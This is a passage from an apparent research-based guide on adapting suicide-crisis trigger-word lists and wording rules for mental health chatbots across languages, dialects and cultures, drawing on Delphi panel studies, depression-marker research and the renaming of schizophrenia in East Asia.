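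Borrowing an expert list from another language seems to help little. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish posts on the suicide forum from posts on two lifestyle forums. With the original Korean posts, its accuracy was 85.7% without a suicide list and 86.4% with the automatic Korean one. When they translated the posts into Chinese and added the list by Lv and colleagues, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 79.6%. With English translations, accuracy was 82.8% both with and without an expert English resource. The Korean list had an advantage, since some of its words came from the same forum as the test posts. But translation alone lowered accuracy by three to four percentage points.

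Collecting phrases from native speakers takes the most work. Cheng, Ramos and colleagues did this in *Psychologist in a Pocket* (2016) for an app that screens young Filipinos for depression. They held group discussions with 76 students who had symptoms of depression, interviewed five mental health professionals, and took more words from 18 questionnaires. Eight experts then checked that each keyword belonged to the symptom it was listed under, but this doesn't show how many depressed people the app would find. The students were 17 years old on average, so the list may suit older people poorly.

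It makes sense to start a crisis list with phrases from native speakers and helpline staff, then check the translated English list for anything they forgot. After that, a program can suggest variants for native speakers to accept or reject.

### Dialects and mixed languages

Translators usually write Arabic in its standard form, which people learn at school and read in newspapers. Few people text friends in it, and probably few use it to write to a chatbot late at night.

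| Variety of Arabic | "I want to die" | A common spelling in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Written standard | أريد أن أموت | urid an amut |
| Egyptian | عايز أموت | 3ayez amoot |
| Levantine | بدي موت | biddi moot |
| Moroccan | بغيت نموت | bghit nmout |

An exact entry for the standard sentence misses the other three. An Egyptian woman would write عايزة instead of عايز, so the list needs both forms. Many Arabic speakers type in Latin letters and use digits for sounds that English lacks. If the cleaning step deletes digits, "3ayez" becomes "ayez" and no longer matches. Perhaps because of such difficulties, the two Arabic studies that Schoene and colleagues cite use labelled posts instead of a word list, and other researchers have built a classifier for an Arabic helpline.

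Hindi speakers often use Latin letters too and mix in English, as in *life se thak gaya hoon*, "I'm tired of life". Neither the English entry "tired of living" nor any entry in Hindi script matches this phrase. Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling, so *hoon* may also appear as *hun* or *hu*. The verb also changes with the speaker's gender, so a woman would write *gayi* instead of *gaya*.

A program that identifies a message's language and then picks one list may pick the wrong one for a sentence that mixes languages. Checking every message against every list avoids this but adds false alarms. For example, *mar* is a stem for "die" in romanised Hindi and the word for "sea" in Spanish.

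The Filipino project shows how large a list for mixed language can become. Young Filipinos combine Filipino with English and shorten words in both. Cheng and colleagues gave students printed lists of keywords and asked for at least three abbreviations or other spellings of each, and 328 students completed the lists. The first version of the resulting list had 1,762 keywords and 823,869 spelling variants, about 470 per keyword. A computer can search for that many strings quickly, but no clinician could read them all, so the list loses much of the transparency that makes word matching attractive.

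Crisis language also varies among Spanish-speaking countries. An Argentine who has left the keys at home might say *me quiero matar*, literally "I want to kill myself", and mean only "how annoying". A list for Argentina still needs to include the phrase because some users will mean it literally, but the phrase will cause more false alarms there than in Spain. Slang for dying also differs, such as *palmarla* in Spain and *petatearse* in Mexico.

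Similar gaps exist between varieties of English. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) lists *iont* as a common spelling of "I don't" in African American Vernacular English. The entry "dont want to be here" therefore misses "iont want to be here".

### Counting words instead of matching phrases

Some signs of depression appear in how often people use common words. People with depression tend to say "I", "me" and "my" more often than other people do. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, which summarizes earlier reviews, calls this the most consistent finding about their language. A developer might therefore use LIWC or a similar program to count these words over many conversations and respond when the count rises. Because LIWC exists in many languages, this method can seem ready to use in all of them.

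Counting uses of "I" to detect depression works less well in some languages. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that "I" contributed little to a model for Chinese, partly because depressed users often left out the subject of a sentence. Korean speakers also omit pronouns, and *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link between "I" and the severity of depression in Korean patients, though their bipolar disorder may have hidden one. *Linguistic markers for major depressive disorder* used the Romanian LIWC to study patients with depression in Romania. The editorial *Depression across cultures and linguistic identities* reports that these patients said "we" more often than "I".

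But people with depressive symptoms can use "I" more often than others even in a language that drops pronouns. In *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked students to recall good and bad memories. Those with depressive symptoms used "I" more than the others, but only in the bad memories. The kind of text seems to matter as well as the language.

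Negative words are a more consistent sign of depression than pronouns. Students with depressive symptoms used more of them in both kinds of memory, and the Korean patients used more of them when they were more depressed. *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* found the same in a study of depressed and healthy speakers from Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia. A developer counting words in several languages should therefore start with negative words rather than pronouns. But they indicate low mood, not immediate danger, so they can't replace a list of crisis phrases.

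### The same language, different markers

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, showed that a word can be a marker of depression in one group but not in another that speaks the same language. They studied the Facebook posts of 868 English speakers in the United States, half Black and half White, matched by age and gender, who also completed a standard depression questionnaire. Use of "I" increased with the severity of depression in White participants but was unrelated to it in Black participants, who used the word more overall. Words about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging also increased with depression only in White participants.

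The researchers then trained models to predict depression scores from the posts. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and real scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Posts used for training | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The model trained on Black people's posts still didn't work for them, which suggests that a lack of training data from Black people isn't the only problem. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways the study didn't measure, such as other kinds of words or tone of voice.

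Two critics replied in the same journal. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the result may be specific to Facebook, where posts are public and people who face racism have good reason to share their distress only in private. De Freitas adds that they might tell a chatbot more, because people expect less judgement from it.

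Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, points to the bottom row of the table, where the model trained on Black participants' posts did better on White participants. A model normally works best on the kind of text it learned from. Different markers in the two groups' posts can't explain the result, because the model could have learned the ones Black participants used. Wang also objects that the study omits details such as the size of the training sets and uses an older language model in a way that limits its accuracy.

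The gap between 0.20 and 0.13 could easily be due to chance, however, because each group had only about 434 people. The gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is too large for that. De Freitas's account fits these numbers fairly well, since no model can find distress that people leave out of their posts. But only a study of private messages could test it. Rai and colleagues' results show that a developer can't assume a model will work equally well for everyone who writes in English. But the study measured depression, not suicidal crises, so it doesn't show that phrases like "want to die" work less well for Black users.

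Some of the team have since begun studying other countries. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Sharath Guntuku said they were studying how experiences of mental health differ between cultures. They also plan a chatbot that accounts for these differences when it looks for symptoms of depression.

Dorn and colleagues found the opposite error, false alarms, when they tested programs that detect emotions in text on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. Only African American speakers of African American Vernacular English labeled the emotions in tweets with many features of the dialect. Among tweets that weren't angry, SpanEmo, a popular model, detected anger in 25% of those in general American English and 60% of those in the dialect. Swearing influenced the models and the annotators who didn't speak the dialect more than the annotators who did.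 Only three annotators spoke it, and the tweets are more than ten years old, but the difference is large. The Chinese suicide list has a category for anger that includes the equivalent of "damn it", and an English translation of that category would probably also cause false alarms for speakers of the dialect.

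## Rules about saying the word "suicide"

When a trigger word starts the crisis procedure, the chatbot has to reply. Under English-language guidance, a helper should ask directly about suicide, use the terms "suicide" or "died by suicide", and not say "commit suicide". A developer can turn this advice into two lexical rules, one requiring the reply to contain "suicide" and the other forbidding any form of "commit suicide".

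The advice to ask directly and to say "suicide" is part of Mental Health First Aid, a training programme that began in Australia in 2000. It teaches the public to support someone in a mental health crisis until professional help arrives. Its suicide guidelines come from a Delphi study, in which experts vote on statements over several rounds. In *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, Ross, Kelly and Jorm (2014) put 436 statements to 41 professionals and 35 people who had been suicidal, all from English-speaking countries. A statement needed the support of at least 80% of each group, and 164 passed.

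Researchers elsewhere have since translated these statements and asked local panels to vote on them. The statements describe what a friend, relative or neighbour should do, and a panel might let a trained counsellor ask questions that it would not want a neighbour to ask. The panels also did not consider chatbots, so their votes are only indirect evidence about what a chatbot should say.

### How panels in other countries voted

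Three papers whose titles begin *Cultural adaptation of the mental health first aid guidelines* adapt the guidelines for China (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2020), Sri Lanka (Chandrasiri, Fernando and colleagues, 2021) and Brazil (Requena, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2022). *Development of mental health first-aid guidelines for suicide risk* (Encina-Zúñiga, Rodante and colleagues, 2023) does the same for Argentina and Chile.

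| Country | People voting in round 1 | Support needed | Statements kept | Statements added | Vote on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 56 in one panel | 80% | 141 of 141 | 11 | Rejected nothing |
| Sri Lanka | 130 professionals, 18 patients and carers | 80% of each panel | 153 of 168 | 12 | Rejected "suicide" or "died by suicide" as the terms to use |
| Brazil | 60 in one panel | 80%, or 75% in round 2 | 123 of 161 | 22 | Rejected the same statement, with 65% in favour |
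| Argentina and Chile | 27 professionals, 22 people with lived experience | 80% of each panel; in round 2, 80% of one and 75% of the other | 139 of 179 | 50 | Rejected the advice to avoid "commit suicide" |

The Sri Lankan abstract says that the panels kept 153 statements, as in the table, but the paper also says that they excluded 14 of the 168, which would leave 154. Encina-Zúñiga and colleagues describe all 139 of their statements as English in origin, but their voting figures add up only if the researchers wrote 11 of them themselves. The panels therefore seem to have kept 128 of the 168 translated statements.

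China's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Before the vote, the translators had already replaced services that Chinese people can't easily use, for example by changing a hospital emergency department to one at a specialised mental health institute. The Chinese questionnaire also had no section on adolescents, the section in which the panels in Brazil, Argentina and Chile rejected several statements. Half the Chinese panel worked for crisis hotlines in Shanghai or Beijing, and all but two members had been to university, so their approval is weak evidence of how a farmer in Gansu would react to the same words.

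Brazil's rejection is also less decisive than it sounds. Panellists could call a statement essential, important, unimportant or unfit for inclusion, or answer "depends/don't know". Only the first two answers counted as support. If all 60 people voted on the wording statement, 39 supported it, and nine more votes would have put it in the guidelines. Some of the other 21 may have thought, reasonably, that the right term depends on the situation. In Sri Lanka, by contrast, Chandrasiri and colleagues report "very low" agreement, so a slightly different cut-off would not have changed the result.

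The panels also treated required and banned wording differently. According to Encina-Zúñiga and colleagues, only panelists in Argentina and Chile, among the four studies, rejected the advice against stigmatizing terms such as "commit suicide" or a "failed" attempt. If so, the Sri Lankan and Brazilian panels agreed to avoid those terms but did not want to require the recommended ones. A developer should therefore translate and test the two rules separately.

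### Asking about a plan

The guidelines also tell the helper to ask whether the person has a plan, and to follow up with direct questions about how, when and where. Brazil rejected the question about having a plan, although 63% were in favour. Three of the studies give first-round votes on the follow-up questions by type of panellist.

| Support for asking how, when and where | Professionals | People with lived experience, including carers |
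|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 95% | 76% |
| Sri Lanka | 85% | 78% |
| Argentina and Chile | 85% | About half |

People with lived experience in English-speaking countries were just as hesitant as the Sri Lankan patients and carers, so the reluctance may not be specific to Sri Lankan culture, though Chandrasiri and colleagues attribute it partly to local beliefs about suicide. The statement stayed in the English-speaking countries' guidelines because that study's rules allowed a second vote. The Sri Lankan panel had only 18 patients and carers, so 78% means 14 people, and one more endorsement would have met the threshold.

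Two papers disagree about what happened next in Sri Lanka. Chandrasiri and colleagues list statements about exploring the plan among those the panels dropped, while Encina-Zúñiga and colleagues say the panels accepted direct questions about plans. Only seven patients and carers took part in the second round, so either result would rest on very few people.

In the newest of these studies, *Co-developing suicide prevention guidelines for Pakistan*, Kiran, Colucci and colleagues (2025) started from guidelines for Indonesia, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and refugees, and translated 564 statements into Urdu. The panels were 45 professionals, including religious scholars and a police officer, and 27 people with lived experience. In the first round, the panels accepted that a helper should ask a suicidal person about a plan.

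The same panels rejected "talking or writing about death, dying, or suicide" as a warning sign. Kiran and colleagues connect this with evidence that more than 65% of people treated for self-harm in Pakistan had not told anyone about it, even indirectly. If people in danger seldom raise the subject, trigger words will seldom detect them, and a chatbot that asks only after a trigger word will often not ask.

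### What the panels added

The panels added statements that translation alone would have missed, many of them about family. The Sri Lankan panel wanted the helper to tell close relatives if the person has a suicide plan. The Brazilian panel wanted the helper to contact the family and, where possible, share the safety plan with someone close. The Chinese panel added questions about whom the person lives with and which relatives or friends they trust.

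Involving relatives can endanger some users, a risk that China's rule on contacting guardians also carries. Chandrasiri and colleagues point out that conflict with relatives is a major risk factor for suicide in Sri Lanka, particularly for women. In Pakistan, one new warning sign was resentment at having married someone the person did not choose. Telling such a user to "talk to your family" might send her to the people she fears.

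Some additions are about tone. The Brazilian panel wanted helpers to use common terms that the person can easily understand, which matters for a chatbot whose translated script uses clinical words. The Pakistani panel told helpers not to use religion to make someone feel guilty, but accepted encouraging people who already practise to pray. A word list can't distinguish these cases, because both replies may contain "God" or "prayer".

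### What agreement in English can show

An earlier comparison, *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions* (Jorm, Ross and Colucci, 2018), found more agreement between countries. It combined six Delphi studies, which had eight panels in total: professionals and people with lived experience from English-speaking countries, professionals in India, Japan, the Philippines and Sri Lanka, and professionals and advocates who work with refugees and immigrants. All eight panels endorsed 18 actions, including asking whether the person has a plan and when they intend to carry it out. The panels from India, the Philippines and Sri Lanka agreed on 15 more, including that the helper should not avoid the word "suicide".

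Jorm and colleagues also calculated how closely each pair of panels agreed on which statements deserved support. The correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.92, with the highest between the two English-speaking panels. Correlations between those panels and the Asian ones ranged from 0.60 to 0.79.

Two panels whose ratings correlate highly can still produce different guidelines. If one panel rated every statement 20 points lower than another, the correlation would be perfect, but the first panel would accept far fewer statements. Something like this happened in Japan, where panellists often answered "don't know/depends". Even after the researchers lowered the cut-off there to 70%, only 56 of 176 statements passed. A correlation over a hundred statements also doesn't show whether the panels agreed on any single statement, such as the one on which word to use.

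The more serious limitation is that every panel rated the statements in English. Colucci, Kelly and colleagues (2011) explain in *Mental Health First Aid guidelines for helping a suicidal person* that they required fluent written English from their Japanese panel because translating the questionnaire would have cost too much. All 32 members were mental health professionals, and nine had trained partly abroad, mostly in the United States. Professionals who can complete a survey in English are more likely than their colleagues to have learned the English-language approach to suicide, so some of the agreement may come from shared training.

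Rating in English also leaves the translator's question unanswered. A Sri Lankan psychiatrist who agrees that helpers should not avoid the word "suicide" has approved only the English word. The usual Sinhala expression is *siya divi nasā gænīma*, roughly "destroying one's own life", and the psychiatrist has not said whether a helper should use it with a frightened person.

The two Sri Lankan studies fit this explanation. In the earlier study, 14 professionals working in English agreed that the helper should not avoid the word. In the later one, most professionals chose the Sinhala questionnaire, all the patients and carers received it, and both panels rejected "suicide" and "died by suicide" as the terms to use. The statements differed and the later panels were much more varied, so language may not be the cause. Chandrasiri and colleagues acknowledge that people may understand the English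 and Sinhala terms differently, but consider this a minor problem because the guidelines contain little technical language. They are probably right about most of the statements, but the meaning of a statement about which word to say depends on how that word is translated, and a single health professional did the translation.

### Bad fit or shared stigma?

When a panel rejects a wording rule, the rule may not suit the culture, in which case the developer should drop it. But the panellists may instead share the discomfort that the rule is meant to overcome, and dropping it would then leave suicidal people facing the same silence as before.

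Requena and colleagues offer both explanations for Brazil. They suggest that stigma explains the votes on the wording statement, citing evidence of stigmatizing attitudes among Brazilian health professionals. For the votes on direct questions, they suggest that Brazilians tend to avoid bluntness to prevent conflict, but their only source is an online guide to Brazilian culture. Chandrasiri and colleagues favour stigma. None of the studies measured the panellists' own attitudes to suicide or reported their reasons for these votes, so both explanations are guesses.

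Judging by the votes, stigma alone does not seem to make people reject direct talk about suicide. The Pakistani panels accepted the question about a plan, even though attempting suicide was a crime there until recently and families fear for their honour if anyone finds out about an attempt. Lu and colleagues describe a common belief in China that a suicide disgraces the family, yet their panel rejected nothing. However, most of the Pakistanis with lived experience filled in the survey face to face with a researcher, which may have made them more agreeable.

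In Argentina and Chile, both panels accepted that asking about suicide does not make people more likely to act, and they added a statement that asking can reduce the risk. About half of the panellists with lived experience still did not want the helper to ask about the details of a plan, so ignorance about risk doesn't explain these votes well either. Encina-Zúñiga and colleagues think these panellists may have worried that an untrained person would ask badly and lose the other person's trust. The same worry could apply to a clumsy chatbot.

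The vote on "commit suicide" in Argentina and Chile looks more like stigma, and Encina-Zúñiga and colleagues interpret it that way, especially because professionals supported the advice even less than people with lived experience did. But language could also explain it. Spanish speakers use the verb *suicidarse*, which contains no word for "commit", more often than the phrase *cometer suicidio*. A panellist could reasonably consider it unimportant to avoid a phrase that few people use. The same panels did consider wording important in general, since they rejected a statement that asking about suicidal thoughts matters more than the exact wording.

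Differences between professionals and patients, between survey languages and between translations could account for much of the pattern. The evidence for a simple clash of cultures or for simple prejudice is weak. A developer can investigate further at little cost by holding comprehension interviews with local people and also asking how they would answer two or three versions of the question and whether they would keep typing. The interviews should include people who have been suicidal, since their votes differed most from those of the professionals.

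### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

Many people fear that asking someone about suicide will give them the idea. In the comparison by Jorm and colleagues, English-speaking panels were much more likely than several other panels to endorse the statement that asking cannot do this. If the fear were justified, a rule requiring chatbots to ask about suicide would be dangerous in every language.

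Research doesn't support the fear that asking about suicide is harmful. Chandrasiri and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues, which covered 13 studies. None found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people asked about them, and some results suggested that asking may help people who are already seeking treatment. This is good evidence, but it doesn't cover every setting. Encina-Zúñiga and colleagues note that low- and middle-income countries produce less than 15% of suicide research. In the reviewed studies, the questions also came from researchers or clinicians, not chatbots.

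The review compares asking about suicide with not asking. It does not show that a question with the word "suicide" works better than an equally clear question without it. "Are you thinking about ending your life?" is hard to misunderstand, but a matcher that requires "suicide" would reject it. The evidence therefore supports a rule that the chatbot must ask clearly, with the wording left to people who know the language.

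In practice, the required wording becomes a list of clear expressions, any one of which is enough. A Spanish list could include *suicidarte* and *quitarte la vida* ("take your life"). A French list needs *mettre fin à tes jours* ("end your days") for France and *t'enlever la vie* ("take your life") for Quebec, plus the formal *vous* forms. "Died by suicide" can't be used in any language to ask about the user's own thoughts, because it describes someone who is already dead.

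Native speakers also have to decide which phrases to exclude. A tactful German might ask *Willst du dir etwas antun?*, literally "Do you want to do something to yourself?" This could mean cutting or suicide, so a "yes" would not establish which procedure the chatbot should follow. Spanish speakers may ask whether someone is thinking of doing *una tontería*, "something silly". People understand this in context, but it belittles the person's feelings, and someone who is ashamed can easily answer "no".

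Developers could also let a chatbot ask whether the user is thinking of suicide but leave detailed questions about method and timing to a human counsellor. The votes in Argentina and Chile only partly support this division, because most professionals endorsed detailed questions from a first aider, while about half of the people with lived experience did not. This division would make sense only where the chatbot can connect the user to a counsellor.

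### The objection to "commit suicide"

Critics of "commit suicide" argue that the verb, which is also used for crimes and sins, recalls a time when the law punished suicide, adds to the shame of bereaved families, and discourages people from seeking help. In "Commit* to change?", Nielsen, Padmanathan and colleagues (2016) found the phrase in 34% of 2,298 articles published in three leading suicide journals between 2000 and 2015, though its use fell from 33% of articles in the first year to 13% in the last. They called on journals to ban it, except in quotations.

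Nielsen and colleagues quote the World Health Organization's 2008 advice to journalists, which rejects the phrase "committed suicide" because it implies criminality. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) discourages both "committed" and "completed" suicide in *The Language of Suicide* (2022), the second because it suggests earlier attempts that may never have happened. Canada's crisis line recommends "died by suicide", "took their own life" or "ended their life" in *Talking about suicide safely*.

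Some of the researchers who made the 2016 appeal later acknowledged that, as far as they knew, such advice rested on anecdotes about what affected people wanted. To ask these people directly, they ran an online survey, which 1,679 people completed (Padmanathan, Biddle and colleagues, 2019, *Language use and suicide*). The main analysis covered people in English-speaking countries who had been suicidal or personally knew someone who had been. These participants rated phrases from 1 (not acceptable) to 5 (acceptable).

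| Phrase | Median rating | Middle half of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Took their own life | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Died by suicide | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Attempted suicide | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Successful suicide | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Near miss | 1 | 1 to 2 |

Opinions varied more on "committed suicide" than on any other phrase. People whose only experience of suicide was their own thoughts or attempts gave it a median acceptability rating of 4. Those who knew someone else affected gave it 3, and those who had encountered suicide only through work or volunteering gave it 2. The last group had only 33 members, but the pattern raises doubts about the ban, because the people whom professionals hope to protect objected to the phrase least.

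Asked to choose the single most appropriate term for a death, 367 respondents picked "commit suicide" and 211 picked "took their own life". Another 181 picked "commit suicide" as the least appropriate. One bereaved parent wrote, "Do not tell ME what my son did!" Another objected to the phrase, saying, "My son was not a criminal!"

The survey measured how acceptable people find each phrase and did not measure harm. Its respondents were mostly university-educated women, and the researchers recruited partly through their own networks and charities, some of which had campaigned against "commit suicide". This probably made the ban look more popular than it is. Even respondents who preferred "commit suicide" generally accepted the alternatives, giving "took their own life" a median of 5 and "died by suicide" a median of 4. Avoiding the phrase in a chatbot will therefore offend very few English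 speakers and spare others from being upset.

The survey also shows a conflict between the two English rules. "Took their own life" was one of the two most acceptable phrases, but a matcher that requires the word "suicide" would reject it. Some respondents liked the phrase because omitting the word made it softer, while others warned that avoiding the word isolates people who are having suicidal thoughts. Critics of "died by suicide" object that it hides the fact that the person acted.

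The ban should apply only to the chatbot's own wording. Nielsen and colleagues exempted quotations because they believe people have the right to describe their experiences in their own terms. If a bereaved father writes that his son committed suicide, the chatbot can say "I'm so sorry that your son died" and not correct his phrase. It should not explain why the phrase is problematic.

### One English ban and three German words

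Banning a single phrase is not enough to reproduce the English rule against "commit suicide" in German. In English, the verb suggests a crime, so a speaker can drop "commit" and keep "suicide". The German verb, *begehen*, is used for committing crimes but also for celebrating an anniversary. The bigger problem is the noun *Selbstmord*, one of the ordinary German words for suicide, which means "self-murder". A ban on *Selbstmord begehen* would still allow *Selbstmord* on its own.

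German has two common alternatives, and each has a different effect.

| German word | Literal meaning | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Selbstmord* | Self-murder | Everyone knows and uses it | Implies a crime |
| *Freitod* | Free death | Implies no crime | Presents suicide as a free choice |
| *Suizid* | Suicide, from Latin | Implies neither | Sounds clinical |

A randomised trial that Arendt, Scherr and colleagues published in 2018 suggests that choosing *Freitod* would be a mistake. A translator who knew only the English objection might well choose it, since it removes the suggestion of guilt. As Padmanathan and colleagues summarize it, the trial compared the effects of the three words, and *Freitod* increased support for suicide among people with incurable diseases. Arendt and colleagues argue that suicide is rarely a free and rational decision, and they recommend *Suizid*.

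The trial found an effect on attitudes and doesn't show that any of the words changes what a suicidal person does. It is still better evidence than a survey of preferences, because participants were randomly assigned the word they saw. The result also matters for translation, since it shows that a word can fully comply with an English rule and introduce a different risk. Back-translation would not reveal the problem, because all three German words translate back as "suicide".

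People in the trial also tended to keep using the word they were given, so a chatbot that writes *Freitod* may lead users to describe their own situation with that word. A language model may also copy the user's vocabulary, so the developer should check replies to messages that already contain *Freitod*.

For German, a sensible version of the rule bans *Freitod* and *Selbstmord* in the chatbot's replies and allows *Suizid* or *sich das Leben nehmen* ("to take one's life"). But users will keep writing *Selbstmord*, so it has to stay on the list of trigger words, along with *Freitod*. A developer who keeps a single list of "bad words" for both purposes could block the messages that most need an answer.

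The German solution doesn't work for Danish, though the languages are closely related. The ordinary Danish word is *selvmord*, also "self-murder", and the natural way to ask about suicidal thoughts is *Har du selvmordstanker?* Banning *selvmord* would stop a Danish chatbot from asking the clearest question it can, and there is better evidence for asking clearly than for avoiding a connotation that many Danes may no longer notice. Dutch speakers can replace *zelfmoord* ("self-murder") with *zelfdoding* ("self-killing"). Japanese has *jisatsu* ("self-killing") and the gentler *jishi* ("self-death"), which some bereaved families prefer. Each language needs its own decision, preferably based on evidence about how the available words affect people.

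### Lists that stay in English

International guidance offers translators limited help with these decisions. IASP's Asia Pacific forum publishes *Language Guidelines*, which lists problematic and preferred terms. These are in English and come from an Australian guide, although the region includes speakers of hundreds of other languages. The document does advise readers to adapt the language to their audience and to consult cultural organisations, elders or faith leaders. #chatsafe, a set of Australian guidelines for young people who discuss suicide on social media, also began with English terms. According to Padmanathan and colleagues, its Delphi panels endorsed "died by suicide" and advised against language that glorifies suicide or implies that it is a crime.

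Translating such a table entry by entry would cause new false alarms. The IASP list discourages "finally at peace" and "can rest at last" because they present suicide as a relief. In Spanish, *que en paz descanse* ("may he rest in peace") is a routine courtesy after the name of anyone who has died. A translated ban could block a chatbot's condolences to a Mexican widow, even if her husband did not die by suicide. But a suicidal user may take "at peace" as encouragement, so the Spanish rule needs to block the phrase for users who are thinking of suicide and allow it for users who are grieving. If a user is both, the chatbot can say that it is sorry for their loss.

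## Rules against stigmatizing words

Developers keep lists of words that a chatbot must not use because they shame or blame people with mental illness. The longer lists include "commit suicide", insults such as "junkie", labels such as "a schizophrenic", and terms such as "noncompliant" for a patient who skips medication. A developer has to decide which English words belong on a list before translating it, and the researchers who make these lists disagree.

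### Four English lists

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons*, searched the medical database PubMed for lists of stigmatizing words in health records and found four that met their criteria. One is based on hospital admission notes, and another on guidance about how to talk about diabetes. For a third, a team expanded an initial list using GPT-3.5 and a program that finds related medical words. Zhou and colleagues removed the diabetes terms and a few compliments, such as "lovely", before comparing the remaining terms.

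| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Entries per list | 53 to 185 |
| Different terms on the four lists together | 321 |
| Terms on at least two lists | 45 |
| Terms on all four lists | 3 ("unwilling", "noncompliant", "nonadherent") |
| Average similarity in meaning | 1.52, where more than 2.5 usually indicates a strong relation |

Most entries on each of the four lists appear on none of the other three. The real overlap is probably slightly higher than these counts suggest, because "nonadherent" and "nonadherence" count as different terms. The similarity score is harder to interpret. It depends on how many steps separate two words in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and it averages over every pair of words from two lists. Even a list compared with itself could get a low average if it contained words as unrelated as "junkie" and "unwilling".

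A general dictionary of negative words can't replace these lists. Zhou and colleagues looked up the lists' entries in a dictionary that rates almost 30,000 words as positive, negative or neutral. The dictionary contained fewer than half of the entries, and it rated about a fifth of those as neutral or positive. It rates "insist" as neutral, for example, but a doctor who writes that a patient "insists" the pain is real suggests that it isn't. It rates "compliant" as positive, though calling a patient compliant praises them for obeying.

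Nobody made these lists for chatbots, or for mental health in particular. "Combative" is a word for clinical notes that the patient may never read, and a chatbot has little reason to call a user that. It might well write "clean", which America's National Institute on Drug Abuse discourages for someone who has stopped taking drugs. But a ban on "clean" also flags harmless advice such as "keep the cut clean". Germans use the borrowed word *clean* for being off drugs and *sauber* for a clean cut, so a ban on *clean* would cause fewer false alarms in German than in English. But a translator who looks up "clean" will find *sauber*, and the German list will then flag advice about cuts and miss *clean* when it refers to drugs.

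Some entries need no translation if the chatbot describes what happened. The diabetes guidance recommends this for records, where a doctor can note how many days a patient took a medicine. In a chat, "You missed your tablets on three days" can replace "you were noncompliant", and it is easy to say in most languages.

### One English word and two Japanese names

Even a complete list of stigmatizing English words would miss some in Japanese. In 1937 a committee of Japanese psychiatrists approved *seishin-bunretsu-byō*, "mind-splitting disease", as the translation of "schizophrenia". The English word comes from the Greek for "split mind", but few English speakers notice this, whereas Japanese readers can see it in the characters. (The Kannada translators who came up with "split mind" had the same problem.) In 1993 a national federation of patients' families wrote to Japan's psychiatric society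 that the Japanese name was humiliating.

According to *Renaming schizophrenia* (Maruta and Matsumoto, 2018), the society set up a committee that narrowed the possible replacements to three. One was *sukizofurenia*, the English word spelled in Japanese, which would have hidden the meaning "split mind" from Japanese readers as well. Another named the illness after Eugen Bleuler, the psychiatrist who coined "schizophrenia". In 2002 the society chose the third, *tōgō-shitchō-shō*. South Korea and Taiwan later replaced similar names.

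| Place | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| Japan (2002) | *seishin-bunretsu-byō*, "mind-splitting disease" | *tōgō-shitchō-shō*, "integration disorder" |
| South Korea (2012; some sources say 2011) | *jeongshin-bunyeol-byung*, "mind-split disorder" | *johyun-byung*, "attunement disorder", from a word for tuning a stringed instrument |
| Taiwan | *jing shen fen lie zheng*, "mind-split disease" | *si jue shi tiao zheng*, "dysfunction of thought and perception" |

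Both Japanese names translate into English as "schizophrenia", which is the proper term in English. An English list therefore has no entry that a translator could turn into a ban on the old name. If a rule requires the chatbot to write "a person with schizophrenia", a translator with an old dictionary could even put the humiliating old name into the required wording. Back-translation would return "schizophrenia", and a reviewer would approve it. Translating the conversation into English before running the matcher also fails, because both names become "schizophrenia".

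In Chinese, the right rule depends on the region. When Maruta and Matsumoto wrote, mainland China and Singapore apparently had no plans to rename schizophrenia. A ban on the old name that suits a user in Taipei would therefore stop a chatbot in Beijing from naming the illness. The developer also cannot use Taiwan's new name in Hong Kong, where people use nearly the same expression for psychosis in general.

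### What changed after the renaming

The clearest change after Japan renamed schizophrenia was that more doctors told patients their diagnosis. *Renaming schizophrenia coupled with proper public education* (Sugihara and Takei, 2013) reports that 37% of patients learned their diagnosis from their doctor in the year before the new name and 65% in the year after. More than 80% of psychiatrists said the new name was easier to convey to patients. *Overview of Stigma against Psychiatric Illnesses and Advancements of Anti-Stigma Activities* reports that the share of patients who learned their diagnosis from their doctor was 70% by 2004.

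The new name may not explain all of the improvement. *The PCOS‐to‐PMOS shift in the broader history of nomenclature changes* points out that clinicians received training and new practice guidelines in the same period. The psychiatrists' society also changed its description of schizophrenia from a progressive illness with a poor outlook to one from which more than half of patients recover, so a doctor in 2003 could offer a better prognosis along with the new name.

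The evidence on attitudes also supports the new name but is weaker. Sugihara and Takei cite a survey in which college students in Tokyo associated the old name with crime more than the new one. Koike (2017), drawing on research that included parents, concludes that the change reduced stigma among adults of various ages. *The impact of renaming schizophrenia on destigmatization* (2024), a review of the Asian experience, also finds an association between new names and better attitudes. But a preference for the new name on a questionnaire doesn't show that people treat those with the diagnosis any better.

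Koike, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of name change of schizophrenia on mass media*, searched 23 million articles published between 1985 and 2013 by four Japanese newspapers and a television news programme. The kinds of words in headlines about schizophrenia were much the same before and after the 2002 name change. The share of negative words was 31.5% in articles on schizophrenia, 16.0% in those on depression and 8.2% in those on diabetes.

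### Does the stigma move to the new word?

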